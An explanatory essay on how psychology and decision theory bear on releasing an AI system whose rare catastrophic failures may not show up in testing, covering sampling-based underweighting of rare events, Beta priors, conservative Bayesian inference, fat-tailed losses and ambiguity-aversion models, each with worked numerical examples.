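Samples of up to 13 are more likely to miss a 1 in 20 event than to include it, and a person who recalls five cases will miss it 77% of the time. If a developer has run 5,000 tests and seen one failure, five runs recalled at random would include that failure only once in a thousand tries. This exaggerates the problem, because failures are more memorable than ordinary runs. But the leading models still fit people's choices well in laboratory experiments, where the rare outcome was also the striking one.

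In studies by Plonsky and colleagues, people were least likely to avoid a gamble three trials after a rare loss and most likely to avoid it 11 to 16 trials after the loss. The researchers call this pattern the wavy recency effect. It suggests that the cases people remember are not simply the latest ones, because people would then avoid the gamble most just after a loss and gradually return to it.

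Plonsky and colleagues explain the wave by assuming that people look for past situations similar to the present one. Suppose a gamble has a 10% chance of losing 10 and otherwise gains 1, while the alternative pays nothing. By trial 64, someone whose last three outcomes were all gains has about 44 similar situations to draw on. If one of the last three was a loss, she has fewer than five, and these are less likely to include another loss. Her chance of choosing the gamble then rises from about 50% to about 60%, although the gamble loses slightly on average.

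Looking for similar sequences is sensible when outcomes follow patterns, but it misleads people here because each draw is independent. Researchers measured the wave in clicks, and there is no obvious way to convert clicks into weeks, so it is unclear what the wave means for organisations that have just had an incident.

### When summaries increase risk-taking

Showing people everyone's results instead of only their own can make them take more risk, even though it is a natural remedy for small samples. Yechiam, Rakow and Newell (2015) reported this finding from a set of three experiments in *Super-underweighting of rare events with repeated descriptive summaries*.

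Participants saw a grid with a safe area and a risky area of 130 cells each. A click on a safe cell usually cost 2 pence. A click on a risky cell usually cost 1 penny, but had a 1 in 200 chance of costing 200 pence. The odds stayed on the screen throughout. Some participants saw only the result of their own click. Others also saw, on every second trial, either the result of one random cell in each area or a summary of all 260 results.

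In the first experiment, with 89 students, the full summaries increased the share of risky choices by 34%, and single random results increased it by 39%. The full summaries had this effect even though they included the large losses. Over 200 trials, a participant would have seen about 100 summaries, which together showed around 65 large losses in the risky area. Someone who clicked only on risky cells and saw no summaries would have had one such loss on average.

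Yechiam and colleagues attribute the effect to frequency. Every summary showed nearly all the risky cells doing better than the safe ones, and people seem to have responded to how many did better rather than to how much the exceptions lost. People took slightly less risk right after a summary that included a large loss, though this result was marginal, and two or more losses had no more effect than one. In a control problem where the risky area did worse about half the time, the summaries made no significant difference.

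The second and third experiments were less conclusive. In the second, only the risky area had summaries, and risky choices rose by 22%. In the third, the researchers raised the large loss to 300, which made average losses about 25% higher in the risky area. Risky choices still rose by 16%, but this difference was not statistically significant on its own. When the researchers combined the two experiments, the effect of full summaries was significant. The extra risk-taking was clearly a worse choice only in the third experiment, because average losses in the two areas were about the same in the others.

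Yechiam and colleagues connect their results to a study of earthquake insurance in California. After the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake, homeowners' estimates of the risk appeared to fall as information about where and how often earthquakes happen became public. This may have been a reasonable correction if they had overestimated the risk before. Such a correction cannot explain the results of Yechiam and colleagues' experiment, because participants knew the odds from the start.

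A developer might circulate an accurate daily report that 9,999 of 10,000 agent runs finished without a serious failure. The report would contain far more data than any one engineer could collect. But if readers respond as these participants did, a long series of such reports could make them more relaxed about a failure rate of 0.0001 than a single statement of the rate and the damage would. No experiment has tested this with AI systems. Yechiam and colleagues also did not test summaries on people with no experience of their own, and many managers are in that position.

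### From laboratory lotteries to catastrophic AI failures

Hertwig and colleagues counted any event with a probability of 20% or less as rare, a limit they called somewhat arbitrary. The rarest event in their study had a probability of 2.5%, which is 125 times the failure rate of 0.0002 that makes release a bad bet in the worked example. The 1 in 200 loss in the grid experiments was still 25 times that failure rate.

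The part of the gap that comes from missed events also applies at lower rates, because it follows from the probability of missing an event. Most samples of up to 6 draws miss a 10% event, and most samples of up to 27 miss a 2.5% event. At a failure rate of 0.0002, most samples of up to 3,465 runs contain no failure, and almost everyone who tries the system a few dozen times will see none.

It is much harder to say what weight people would give to such a small probability. In choices between a risky and a safe option, the gap grew with rarity, but we can't extend that trend from 2.5% to 0.02% with much confidence. Kahneman and Tversky wrote that people either ignore highly unlikely events or overweight them, so people could give this one too little weight or too much.

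Underweighting would matter more if the true failure rate were only slightly above break-even. At a rate of 0.0002, a developer would release the system by mistake if they gave the rate less than 75% of its proper weight. At 0.001, they would make that mistake only if they gave it less than 15%. Many laboratory problems resemble the first case, because researchers choose options with nearly equal expected values so that small differences in weighting show up in people's choices.

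The stakes are also very different. Losing 32 points in the 2004 study cost a student 64 cents, which may be why so many stopped after a few clicks. Some evidence suggests that people search harder when more depends on the choice. In an experiment by Hau and colleagues, raising the payments tenfold increased the typical sample from 11 draws to 33. A gap of 13 points remained, however, and 33 draws would be very unlikely to reveal a failure that occurs at a rate of 0.0002. De Palma and colleagues add that people judge described gambles less optimistically when the stakes are high, and that emotional outcomes such as electric shocks distort their weights more than money does. Developers might therefore give too much weight to a catastrophe they have clearly in mind.

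The most important difference may be whether people know that the rare outcome is possible. A student who never drew the loss of 32 did not know it existed, whereas a developer who tests for wiped records knows that records can be wiped. De Palma and colleagues report that naming all the possible outcomes reduces underweighting when people sample before choosing, though perhaps not when they choose repeatedly with full feedback. The laboratory results should therefore apply less to failures that the developer has specified than to failures of a kind that nobody has thought of.

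In these experiments, "description" usually means the true odds, which nobody can give to a company's board. The board receives a description of a sample, like the participants who were told what someone else had drawn. Those participants' choices were much closer to the samplers' than the choices of people who know the true odds usually are. A written report will not correct for a failure missing from the sample unless it also states which failure rates the sample cannot rule out.

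Hertwig and colleagues give an example with a probability closer to that of a rare AI failure. At the time, parents who looked up a common childhood vaccine could read that about 1 in 14,000 children had seizures after it. Doctors knew this figure too, but they had also seen their own patients. A doctor who had vaccinated 1,000 children would have had a 93% chance of never seeing a seizure. Hertwig and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that this could lead doctors and parents to disagree about whether to vaccinate. Engineers who have watched a system work for months and outside reviewers who have read an estimate of its failure rate could disagree for the same reason.

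The experimenters had set the odds themselves, so they could tell when a choice underweighted a rare outcome. Nobody knows the true failure rate of a new AI system, so a developer who releases one after 500 clean runs may be neglecting a rare failure or may have good reasons from outside the tests to think it very unlikely. Aydogan's model of choices from experience includes such prior beliefs in its explanation of what people choose. A dislike of unknown odds can also change people's choices after sampling.

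## How prior beliefs change the conclusion

Before running any tests, a developer may have good reasons to think a failure is unlikely. An earlier model may have served millions of users without one, or the new system may have no access to anything it could seriously damage. Bayesian statistics represents these reasons with a prior, which is a person's probability distribution over failure rates before seeing the test results. Updating the prior on those results gives a new distribution, called the posterior.

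### The Beta prior

For runs that either pass or fail, the most convenient prior is the Beta distribution. It has two parameters, a and b, and gives each failure rate p a density proportional to

p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1)

Its mean is a / (a + b). Since n clean runs have probability (1 − p)^n, updating on them multiplies the density by (1 − p)^n. The result is another Beta distribution, with b + n in place of b, so

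expected failure rate after n clean runs = a / (a + b + n)

Each clean run adds 1 to *b*, and each failure adds 1 to *a*. The prior therefore works like a set of imaginary earlier runs, of which *a* failed and *b* were clean.

The release decision in the worked example depends only on this expected rate. The net value per use, 150 − 1,000,000 × p, is linear in p, so its average over the posterior equals its value at the posterior mean of p. Release has a positive expected net value if that mean is below 0.00015.

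### Opposite decisions from the same 500 runs

Suppose a cautious developer starts with the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), under which every failure rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. After 500 clean runs, the expected failure rate is 1/502, or about 0.2%. At that rate, each use would lose about 1,840 units on average, so the developer holds the system back.

A confident developer starts with a Beta(1, 9999) prior, which has a mean of one failure in 10,000 runs. After the same 500 runs, the expected rate is 1/10,500, or 0.0095%. Each use would gain about 55 units on average, so this developer releases.

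Both did the arithmetic correctly. But the confident developer expected a gain of 50 units per use before the first run and would have released without testing, so the tests did not change the decision. For any prior of the form Beta(1, b), the 500 runs change the decision only if the prior mean was between 0.00015 and about 0.00016, so almost everyone would make the same decision with or without the tests.

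The cautious developer needs the average, 1/(n + 2), to fall below the break-even rate of 0.00015, which takes 6,665 clean runs. This is about a third of the 20,000 runs needed to bring the 95% upper bound down to break-even, because only the average has to be below that rate. After 6,665 clean runs, there is still a 37% chance that the true rate is above break-even. The confident developer, who releases after 500 runs, accepts a 21% chance.

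A single failure would have doubled the confident developer's expected rate to 2/10,500, or 0.019%, and reversed the decision. If the developer then kept testing without fixing the fault, about 2,800 more clean runs would reverse the decision again. The posterior depends only on the numbers of failures and clean runs, so extending the test after a failure doesn't distort it, although it would distort a confidence bound.

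The average of a prior is not enough to tell how it will respond to tests. Its shape matters too.

| Prior | Mean before tests | Mean after 500 clean runs | Clean runs needed for release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 0.20% | 6,665 |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 50% | 0.10% | 3,333 |
| Beta(1, 99) | 1% | 0.17% | 6,567 |
| Beta(0.1, 9.9) | 1% | 0.020% | 657 |
| Beta(1, 9999) | 0.01% | 0.0095% | 0 |

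The priors Beta(1, 99) and Beta(0.1, 9.9) both have a mean failure rate of one in 100 runs. But Beta(0.1, 9.9) puts most of its probability very close to zero and the rest on rates high enough to show up quickly, so a clean result is much more reassuring than it is under Beta(1, 99). Statisticians use both Beta(1, 1) and Beta(0.5, 0.5) to express ignorance, yet the choice between them changes the number of runs required by a factor of two.

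A uniform prior becomes Beta(1, 9999) after 9,998 clean runs. Anyone who uses Beta(1, 9999) as a prior should therefore have evidence about as strong as those runs. An earlier model's record could provide it, but only to the extent that the new model and its users resemble the old ones.

Readers can still assume a prior when the analysis leaves it out. After 500 clean runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 0.6%. Under a uniform prior, 95% of the posterior lies below almost exactly the same value. A reader who takes the bound to mean "there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 0.6%" has in effect adopted the uniform prior, perhaps without noticing.

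### Weighing the two possible mistakes

With only two hypotheses, dangerous and acceptable, the same reasoning gives a simple rule for how much evidence to demand. Kaur derives it from the loss ratio, the cost of releasing a dangerous system divided by the cost of needlessly delaying an acceptable one. Releasing is the better choice if

P(dangerous) × cost of a dangerous release ≤ P(acceptable) × cost of a needless delay

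where both probabilities take the tests into account. Rearranging, the odds that the system is dangerous must be at most 1 / loss ratio. Those odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the test result, so

required likelihood ratio = 1 / (loss ratio × prior odds)

If a dangerous release is 100 times as bad as a needless delay and the prior odds are even, the tests must produce a likelihood ratio of 0.01 or lower to justify release. The next table keeps the loss ratio at 100 and varies the prior, treating a failure rate of 0.001 as dangerous and 0.0005 as acceptable.

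| Prior probability that the system is dangerous | Required likelihood ratio | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 21 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 4,813 |
| 50% | 0.01 | 9,204 |
| 90% | 0.0011 | 13,595 |

People who disagree moderately about the prior can still agree on a test plan. Someone who puts the probability of danger at 90% needs less than three times as many runs as someone who puts it at 10%, because the number of runs grows only with the logarithm of the odds. The number of runs is much more sensitive to the prior near 1%, where the prior alone almost justifies release. Below about 1%, the rule requires no tests, so a developer can avoid testing by claiming a low enough prior.

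The 500 clean runs have a likelihood ratio of 0.78 for these two rates. With even prior odds, they would justify release only if a dangerous release were at most 1.3 times as bad as a needless delay.

A developer's estimates of benefits and losses determine the loss ratio. In the worked example, a system with a failure rate of 0.001 loses 850 units per use and one with a rate of 0.0001 gains 50, so the loss ratio is 17. With even prior odds, the developer then needs about 3,150 clean runs. A regulator who insists on a ratio of 100 must think that a catastrophe costs more than 1,000,000 units, or that a use is worth less than 150.

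### The worst prior that fits a few stated beliefs

Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial description of someone's prior beliefs. People may be willing to give one, even though few could honestly say that their beliefs follow a full distribution such as Beta(1, 9999). *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018), which applies the method to robots, gives the example of an engineer who is 90% confident that the probability of a catastrophic failure is below 0.001. Infinitely many priors fit this statement. The method updates on the tests and reports the result for the prior that gives the most pessimistic answer.

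Bishop and colleagues developed the approach for safety-critical software, to find out what conclusions a record of failure-free runs can rigorously support. The robot paper argues that caution is especially important in this setting because operators will see only runs without a catastrophe, which can only raise their confidence.

Suppose the developer in the worked example is 90% confident that the failure rate is at most 0.0001 and specifies nothing else about the prior. Before any tests, the worst prior consistent with this puts the other 10% on a system that always fails, so the expected failure rate is about 10%. 500 clean runs rule out such a system. The worst prior now puts 90% on a rate of exactly 0.0001 and 10% on a rate of about 0.0022, which is high enough to raise the expected rate substantially but low enough to have a fair chance of passing the tests. The expected rate after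 these runs is 0.00018, still above break-even, so the developer should hold back. After about 790 clean runs, the worst-case expected rate falls below break-even and the developer can release.

| Confidence that the rate is at most 0.0001 | Clean runs needed for release |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 5,570 |
| 80% | about 1,690 |
| 90% | about 790 |
| 99% | about 75 |

The tests matter far more here than they did for the confident developer with the Beta prior, because the stated belief leaves a real chance that the system is bad, and the 500 runs rule out most of the worst possibilities.

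The engineer's belief about the robot would not support release in the worked example. Someone who is 90% confident that the rate is below 0.001 might place nearly all of that 90% on rates just below 0.001, and then no number of clean runs would bring the worst case any lower. To support release, the developer has to state how confident they are that the rate is below some value smaller than the break-even rate.

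That belief needs support from outside the test results. If the developer became 90% confident because of the 500 clean runs, using those runs in the update would count them twice. Support could come from the record of similar systems in similar use, or from a separately tested safeguard that blocks the dangerous action regardless of what the model does. A general impression that the model behaves well would not be adequate support. Moving from 90% confidence to 99% cuts the required testing by a factor of ten, so an organisation under pressure to release has a strong motive to overstate its confidence.

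The worst-case prior for one question may not be the worst case for another. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of autonomous vehicles, points out that using the wrong one always errs towards optimism. For example, the prior that gives the highest expected failure rate after 500 clean runs implies a 35.4% chance of getting through the next 10,000 uses without a failure. A different prior that fits the same 90% belief implies only 33.7%, so a developer who reported 35.4% as the worst case would be slightly too optimistic.

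People can also state more than one belief, such as 50% confidence that the failure rate is below one value and 90% confidence that it is below a higher one. Each added belief rules out some priors and makes the worst case less severe. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) shows that as the beliefs come closer to specifying a complete Beta prior, the worst case converges to the ordinary Bayesian answer from that prior. Choosing the worst of many priors resembles some theories of decision-making under ambiguity, in which a decision-maker holds several priors at once.

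### When the size of the loss is also uncertain

If nobody has seen a given kind of catastrophe, its harm may be as hard to estimate as its probability. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argues that this uncertainty can dominate the calculation.

The tail of a distribution describes extreme outcomes. In a thin tail, such as that of the normal distribution, probabilities fall so fast that an analyst can safely ignore outcomes beyond some point. In a fat tail, they fall more slowly than exponentially. Weitzman argues that limited experience fattens the tail of the analyst's distribution, even if the underlying process has a thin one, because the analyst must also allow for being wrong about how spread out the outcomes are.

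For example, if a normal distribution's mean and standard deviation are known, the probability of an outcome more than five standard deviations above the mean is about 1 in 3.5 million. If an analyst has to estimate both from ten observations, starting with a standard uninformative prior, the probability of an outcome more than five estimated standard deviations above the estimated mean is about 1 in 2,000. More observations would lower this probability, but observations of extreme outcomes are scarce, so the result continues to depend on the prior.

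Weitzman applied this to the warming that would follow a doubling of carbon dioxide. He averaged 22 published studies and put the chance of more than 7°C at roughly 5% and of more than 10°C at roughly 1%. After allowing for gases that the warming would release from sources such as permafrost, he used a 5% chance of more than 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He called these estimates extremely crude, and his argument doesn't depend on them.

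In Weitzman's model, people are averse to risk and nothing limits the possible damage in advance, so expected losses are infinite. To get a finite answer, he adds a limit based on how much society would give up to reduce the risk of losing civilisation or the natural world. The answer then depends heavily on that amount, which he thinks is very large.

A version of the worked example shows how this could happen. Suppose every catastrophe costs at least 100,000 units, and the probability that it costs more than x is

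P(loss > x) = (100,000 / x)^α

where a smaller α means a fatter tail. If α is 10/9, the average loss is 1,000,000 units, as in the original example, but half of all catastrophes cost less than about 187,000. About 1 in 2,150 costs more than 100 million, and these few account for 46% of the expected loss. Someone who had studied 100 catastrophes would have a 95% chance of never having seen one of them. They would probably set the loss too low and the break-even rate too high.

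If α is 1 or less, the average loss is infinite, and no failure rate above zero would justify release. Capping the loss makes the average finite, but the choice of cap may then determine whether release is justified. With α at 0.5, raising the cap from a billion units to a trillion raises the average loss from about 20 million to about 630 million.

Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, accepts that Weitzman makes an important point about how analysts choose distributions. But he concludes that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many uncertain situations don't meet. Nordhaus (2010) explains that these conditions depend on the structure of the uncertainty and on people's aversion to risk. He agrees that analysts can't use standard cost-benefit analysis when the conditions hold.

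The disagreement is therefore mainly about how often such cases arise. For AI systems, that probably depends on what the system can access. If an agent can access only one company's records, the developer can estimate the most it could destroy, so the expected loss is finite and perhaps easy to bound. If a system could help someone attack a power grid or make a pathogen, the possible loss has no obvious cap, and further testing to refine p would do little to determine the expected loss.

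### Priors in choices from experience

Researchers who study decisions from experience usually assume that people take the frequencies in their samples at face value. On that assumption, someone who draws 8.7 points ten times in a row from a button believes that it always pays 8.7. Aydogan (2021), in *Prior Beliefs and Ambiguity Attitudes in Decision from Experience*, proposes instead that people combine what they see with what they expected. If an outcome has come up k times in N draws, its estimated probability is

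(c × p₀ + k) / (c + N)

where p₀ is its prior probability and c is the number of imaginary draws that the prior is worth. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed this formula, and for two outcomes it is the Beta update in different notation. With p₀ at one half and c at 2, it gives the uniform prior and Laplace's rule of succession, which Laplace applied to the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. After ten identical draws, the rule gives the other outcome a probability of 1/12. In a second stage, the model turns the estimated probabilities into decision weights, as prospect theory does.

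Aydogan's thesis, *Decisions from Experience and from Description* (2017), contains an earlier version of the study with the full estimates. That version fits the model to choices from two groups of existing experiments, using three kinds of prior: none (c = 0), one imaginary draw of each possible outcome, and a value of c fitted to the data.

Glöckner and colleagues supplied four data sets, with about 16,800 choices, that had shown the reversed description–experience gap. The other data showed the usual gap and came from a competition that Erev and colleagues ran at the Technion. In that competition, 80 people sampled a sure outcome and a gamble without knowing which was which, typically drawing about five times. Another 40 people read the odds instead.

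The next table shows how sensitive people's decision weights were to differences in probability when they stood to gain. Lower values mean that people treated different probabilities more alike, and so usually gave small probabilities too much weight.

| Data | Prior assumed for samplers | Read the odds | Sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glöckner and colleagues | None | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| Glöckner and colleagues | One imaginary draw per outcome | 0.81 | 0.65 |
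| Glöckner and colleagues | Fitted | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Erev and colleagues | None | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| Erev and colleagues | Fitted | 0.60 | 0.39 |

In the data from Glöckner and colleagues, accounting for prior beliefs removed about half of the gap. People had seemed to give rare outcomes too much weight partly because they had reasonably estimated that those outcomes were more likely than the frequencies they had seen. For losses, most of the gap remained.

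The competition data needed a further assumption, because the samplers didn't know which outcomes were possible. Suppose someone draws 8.7 every time from button A, and usually draws 9.6 from button B but once loses 6.4. She may suspect that A also has a bad outcome she hasn't drawn yet. If she then chooses B, she may have weighed the loss of 6.4 properly but doubted that A was safe. An observer who assumes that she trusts her sample will conclude instead that she underweighted the loss.

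The fitted values in the last row of the table assume that people thought any outcome they had seen could come from either button. On this assumption, after five draws from a button, people gave a probability of about 5.5% to an outcome they had never drawn from it. Samplers then appear to overweight rare outcomes at least as much as people who read the odds, although the remaining difference is not statistically significant. Aydogan also notes that when the analysis uses the frequencies people saw instead of the true odds, these data show less overweighting after sampling but no underweighting, even without a prior.

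Models with a prior usually fitted better. In the competition data, the evidence favoured a fitted prior over none by more than 1,000 to 1, after a penalty for the extra parameter. But a prior of one full imaginary draw per outcome did worse than no prior in the same data. In one of the four data sets from Glöckner and colleagues, the fitted c was negative, meaning that people treated rare outcomes as even rarer than in their samples. Nobody asked the participants what they had expected, so the priors are inferences from their choices, and other assumptions might fit equally well.

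This explanation of apparent underweighting applies only when people doubt the option that looks safe. In the worked example, not releasing is worth exactly zero, so there is nothing to doubt. The explanation would fit better if the alternative were to keep an older system that had also never failed in tests. A developer might then choose the new system because they distrust the old one, not because they are careless about the risk.

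### How strongly people react to new evidence

Bayes' rule also determines how much evidence should change someone's mind, but people don't always follow it. Aydogan cites a 1992 study by Griffin and Tversky in which people paid close attention to the proportion in a sample and too little to its size. In clean test results, the proportion of failures is always zero, so someone who judged by proportion would be about as reassured by 50 clean runs as by 5,000.

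Moreno and Rosokha (2016), in *Learning Under Compound Risk vs. Learning Under Ambiguity*, tested whether people react differently when they don't know how the odds arose. They had 113 Purdue University students choose between a fixed sum and a bet that paid $33 if the next marble from an urn was black and $5 if it was white. Each urn held four marbles, one, two or three of them black. One group watched the random procedure used to choose the urn, so they could work out the odds of each mix. The other group knew only that the urn held one black marble, one white marble and two of unknown colour. Everyone saw four batches of three draws, with each marble put back after it was drawn, and made a new set of choices after each batch.

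Moreno and Rosokha fitted a model in which beliefs start from a Beta prior and each batch counts β times as much as the one before. A Bayesian would have a β of 1. The estimated β was 1.0 for the group that knew the procedure and 1.4 for the group that didn't. The two groups started with similar priors, both worth about five draws and slightly weighted against black, so they differed in how they learned. With a β of 1.4, the twelve draws count as if they were about thirty, and the last batch counts nearly three times as much as the first.

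The result is less certain than it looks because the statistical test treats every choice as separate evidence, even though all the students in a session saw the same draws and there were only six sequences for each type of urn. The estimate under ambiguity also varied between groups, from about 1.2 for men to 1.7 for women. By contrast, *The Effect of Learning on Ambiguity Attitudes* (2018) reports an experiment in which people's subjective probabilities were close to the true frequencies and their choices moved towards expected utility as they learned more, although substantial deviations remained.

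If people overreact to AI test results to a similar degree, the cautious developer's decision would not change. Counting 500 clean runs as 1,250 gives an expected failure rate of 0.08%, still about five times break-even. Overreaction would matter more for someone whose estimate is already close to break-even. It could raise or lower their estimate, since a recent failure would also count for too much. The model can't be used to estimate the size of the effect in a long test, because if each batch really counted 1.4 times as much as the one before, only the last few would matter after a few dozen batches.

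## How attitudes to unknown probabilities change the choice

The cautious and the confident developer each had a single prior. A developer who finds both priors defensible, and has no reason to prefer either, has two expected failure rates, one above break-even and one below, which lead to opposite decisions. Under the Bayesian approach, this developer should give each prior a weight and average them. But many people make choices that no set of weights can explain, and some decision theorists consider those choices reasonable.

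### Ellsberg's two urns

The standard example comes from *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961). As in the earlier illustration of risk and ambiguity, the first urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the second holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. The player picks an urn to draw from and wins $100 if the ball is red. She then picks again, with the same prize for a black ball. Ellsberg expected many people to pick the first urn both times.

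No single probability explains this pair of choices. Let q be the player's probability of drawing red from the second urn. If she prefers the first urn when betting on red, q must be below 1/2. If she also prefers it when betting on black, 1 − q must be below 1/2, so q must be above 1/2. The prize is the same in every bet, so the contradiction doesn't depend on how much she values money.

Ellsberg did not run the experiment. Sozzo (2019), in *Representing Attitudes Towards Ambiguity in Hilbert Space*, reports a version with 200 people. Of these, 158 chose the known urn both times, 26 chose the unknown urn both times, and 16 switched. The questionnaire had no option for saying the urns were equally good, so some of the 158 may have had no preference.

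Ambiguity aversion is a preference for known probabilities over comparable unknown ones. It conflicts with Savage's axioms, consistency conditions which imply that a person acts as if she had one probability distribution and maximised expected utility. Ellsberg argued that many reasonable people do not want to follow these axioms, and that their choices are deliberate and follow a rule.

In the worked example, holding the system back is worth zero whatever the failure rate, so it is like betting on the known urn. But a developer who holds back isn't necessarily averse to ambiguity. The cautious developer decided to hold back by calculating an ordinary expected value from a single prior.

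### Choosing with more than one prior

Theorists have proposed several decision rules for people who consider more than one prior. *Elicitation of ambiguous beliefs with mixing bets* (Schmidt, 2019) gives the formulas for some of them. Let C be the set of priors a person considers, and let V(P) be the expected utility of an option under prior P.

Maxmin expected utility, from Gilboa and Schmeidler, judges each option by its worst prior:

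maxmin value = lowest V(P) in C

The person then picks the option with the highest maxmin value. A weighted form, alpha-maxmin, also gives some weight to the best prior:

alpha-maxmin value = α × lowest V(P) + (1 − α) × highest V(P)

With α at 1 this is ordinary maxmin, and with α at 0 the person looks only at the best case. The smooth model, from Klibanoff and colleagues, uses every prior. Each gets a weight μ(P), and a function φ transforms the expected utilities before the person averages them:

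smooth value = Σ μ(P) × φ(V(P))

If φ is a straight line, this is the Bayesian average. If φ is concave, meaning it flattens as V(P) rises, priors with a low V(P) lower the total more than priors with a high V(P) raise it.

All three models can produce Ellsberg's choices. Suppose the player thinks the second urn holds 40 or 60 red balls, and utility equals dollars. A bet on the first urn is worth $50. Under maxmin, a bet on either colour from the second urn is worth $40. Under alpha-maxmin, it is worth less than $50 whenever α is above one half. In the smooth model with equal weights and a square root for φ, it scores the average of √40 and √60, about 7.04, while a bet on the first urn scores √50, about 7.07.

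### The same 500 runs under each rule

Suppose the developer in the worked example considers both earlier priors plausible, the uniform Beta(1, 1) and the confident Beta(1, 9999). After 500 runs without a failure, release has an expected loss of about 1,842 units per use under the uniform prior and an expected gain of about 55 under the confident one.

A Bayesian who gave each prior a weight of one half beforehand has to update the weights as well. The confident prior had given 500 clean runs a 95% chance. The uniform prior had given them a chance of only 1 in 501, because under it most failure rates are high. The result therefore cuts the weight of the uniform prior from 50% to about 0.2%. The expected failure rate is

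0.998 × 0.0095% + 0.002 × 0.2% ≈ 0.0099%

This is below the break-even rate of 0.015%, so the Bayesian releases the system. A maxmin chooser who updates each prior separately withholds it, because the worst prior gives a loss of 1,842 units. Under alpha-maxmin, a weight of about 3% on the worst prior is enough to make the chooser withhold it.

| Rule | Value of release per use after 500 clean runs | Clean runs needed for release |
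|---|---|---|
| Bayesian average, equal weights beforehand | +51 | 138 |
| Smooth model, expected losses count ten times | +16 | 424 |
| Alpha-maxmin, α = 0.1 | −135 | 1,405 |
| Alpha-maxmin, α = 0.5 | −894 | 4,341 |
| Maxmin | −1,842 | 6,665 |

The smooth row uses a φ that leaves expected gains unchanged and multiplies expected losses by ten, so its value is not a plain expected value. After 500 runs, this chooser would withhold only if the multiplier exceeded about 14. The smooth chooser is much closer to the Bayesian than to the other two because, like the Bayesian, it updates the weights on the priors.

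The rules differ mainly in how they use the test results. A Bayesian uses a clean result to update both the estimated failure rate and the weight on each prior. Maxmin with separate updating revises the estimated failure rate under each prior, but it doesn't discount priors that predicted the results badly. The uniform prior therefore still determines the choice, even though it gave the observed result only about 1/477 of the probability that the confident prior did. The value of α doesn't change with the evidence either, so giving the uniform prior a weight of 3% after the tests is a much stronger commitment to it than it may seem.

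A maxmin chooser could avoid this by dropping priors that fit badly. For example, a developer might discard any prior under which the results were less than a hundredth as probable as under the best-fitting prior. That developer would drop the uniform prior here and release. But the developer has to pick the cut-off, and the decision may depend on it.

### Likely and unlikely, gains and losses

People's attitudes to ambiguity seem to depend on whether the outcome is a gain or a loss and on how likely it is. Ellsberg's bets offer a gain with a probability of about one half, whereas a catastrophic AI failure is an unlikely loss. Sozzo gives the example of a patient whose doctor estimates the chance that he has a serious disease. Other doctors put the chance much higher or much lower. If the first estimate is low, the higher ones frighten the patient and he prefers the single known figure, but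 if it is high, the lower ones give him hope and he prefers that the doctors disagree.

In two experiments on stock indices, Baillon and Bleichrodt (2015), in *Testing Ambiguity Models through the Measurement of Probabilities for Gains and Losses*, found that people were averse to ambiguity for likely gains and unlikely losses, but preferred it for unlikely gains and likely losses. By this account, people who read that a system has a small but unknown chance of causing a catastrophe would lean towards holding it back.

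A larger experiment gave weaker support. Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann (2015), in *Ambiguity Aversion is the Exception*, assigned more than 500 people to gains, losses or a mixture, with a chance of either 50% or 10%. In the unlikely-loss treatment, people started with €20 and compared a known 10% chance of losing it with a draw from a bag of up to ten colours in unknown proportions. They lost the money if a colour they had chosen came up, and because they chose it, they had no reason to suspect a rigged bag. The researchers found the usual aversion to ambiguity for gains with a 50% chance, but neutrality or a preference for ambiguity in the other treatments with only gains or only losses. The aversion to ambiguous unlikely losses is therefore less well established than the aversion in Ellsberg's own example.

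Even a 10% chance is far above the failure rates at issue in a release. In *Zooming in on Ambiguity Attitudes*, Baillon and Emirmahmutoglu (2018) tested lower chances, with €300 at stake. They filled a bag with tickets numbered between 1 and 200 and told 99 students neither how many tickets it held nor which numbers were on them. Each student bet on between one and six numbers. For every bet, the researchers found the matching probability, which is the known chance that the student considered as good or bad as the bet.

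Suppose a student treats a bet on each of two numbers as equivalent to a 1% chance, but a bet covering both numbers as equivalent to only a 1.5% chance. She gives the rare events more weight separately than in combination, which is how Baillon and Emirmahmutoglu define overweighting. They can measure this without knowing what she believes about the bag. They found overweighting overall, and more of it for losses, although about a third of the students were close to neutral. Someone who overweights rare events might pay more for two narrow insurance policies than for one policy covering both risks, which a seller could exploit. Similarly, a safety report that lists ten rare failures separately might alarm a board more than one that gives their combined rate.

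*Ambiguity aversion and comparative ignorance* (Fox and Tversky, 1995) suggests that people's aversion to unknown odds disappears when they judge a bet with unknown odds by itself instead of beside one with known odds. A board might therefore be more wary of a new system when comparing it with an old one whose failure rate is well measured.

In *The Distribution of Ambiguity Attitudes*, von Gaudecker, Wogrolly and Zimpelmann (2022) measured attitudes to unknown probabilities six times in a broad population sample. The attitudes varied widely between people but were stable over time. If the same is true of people who approve releases, the decision could depend on who makes it.

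### Sampling can reverse the preference

All of these bets were described to people. When people instead learn about a bet by sampling its outcomes, they often choose as if a rare outcome were less likely than it is. Someone reading a report could therefore give an unlikely loss too much weight, while someone who watched the tests could give the same loss too little. A developer is usually in a mixed position, with some experience of the system but no stated probability.

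In Ert and Trautmann (2014), *Sampling experience reverses preferences for ambiguity*, 56 participants chose between two chances to win a prize worth about 50 cents. One chance had a stated probability, which ranged from 10% to 90% across five problems. The other had the same probability, but participants were not told this. Of the participants, 24 chose from the descriptions alone, and 32 could first sample the unknown option for as long as they liked.

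Without sampling, fewer people chose the unknown option as the stated probability of winning rose. With sampling, this trend reversed, and more people chose the unknown option when it usually won. The aversion to it at 50% also disappeared. Typical participants drew only 11 to 15 times.

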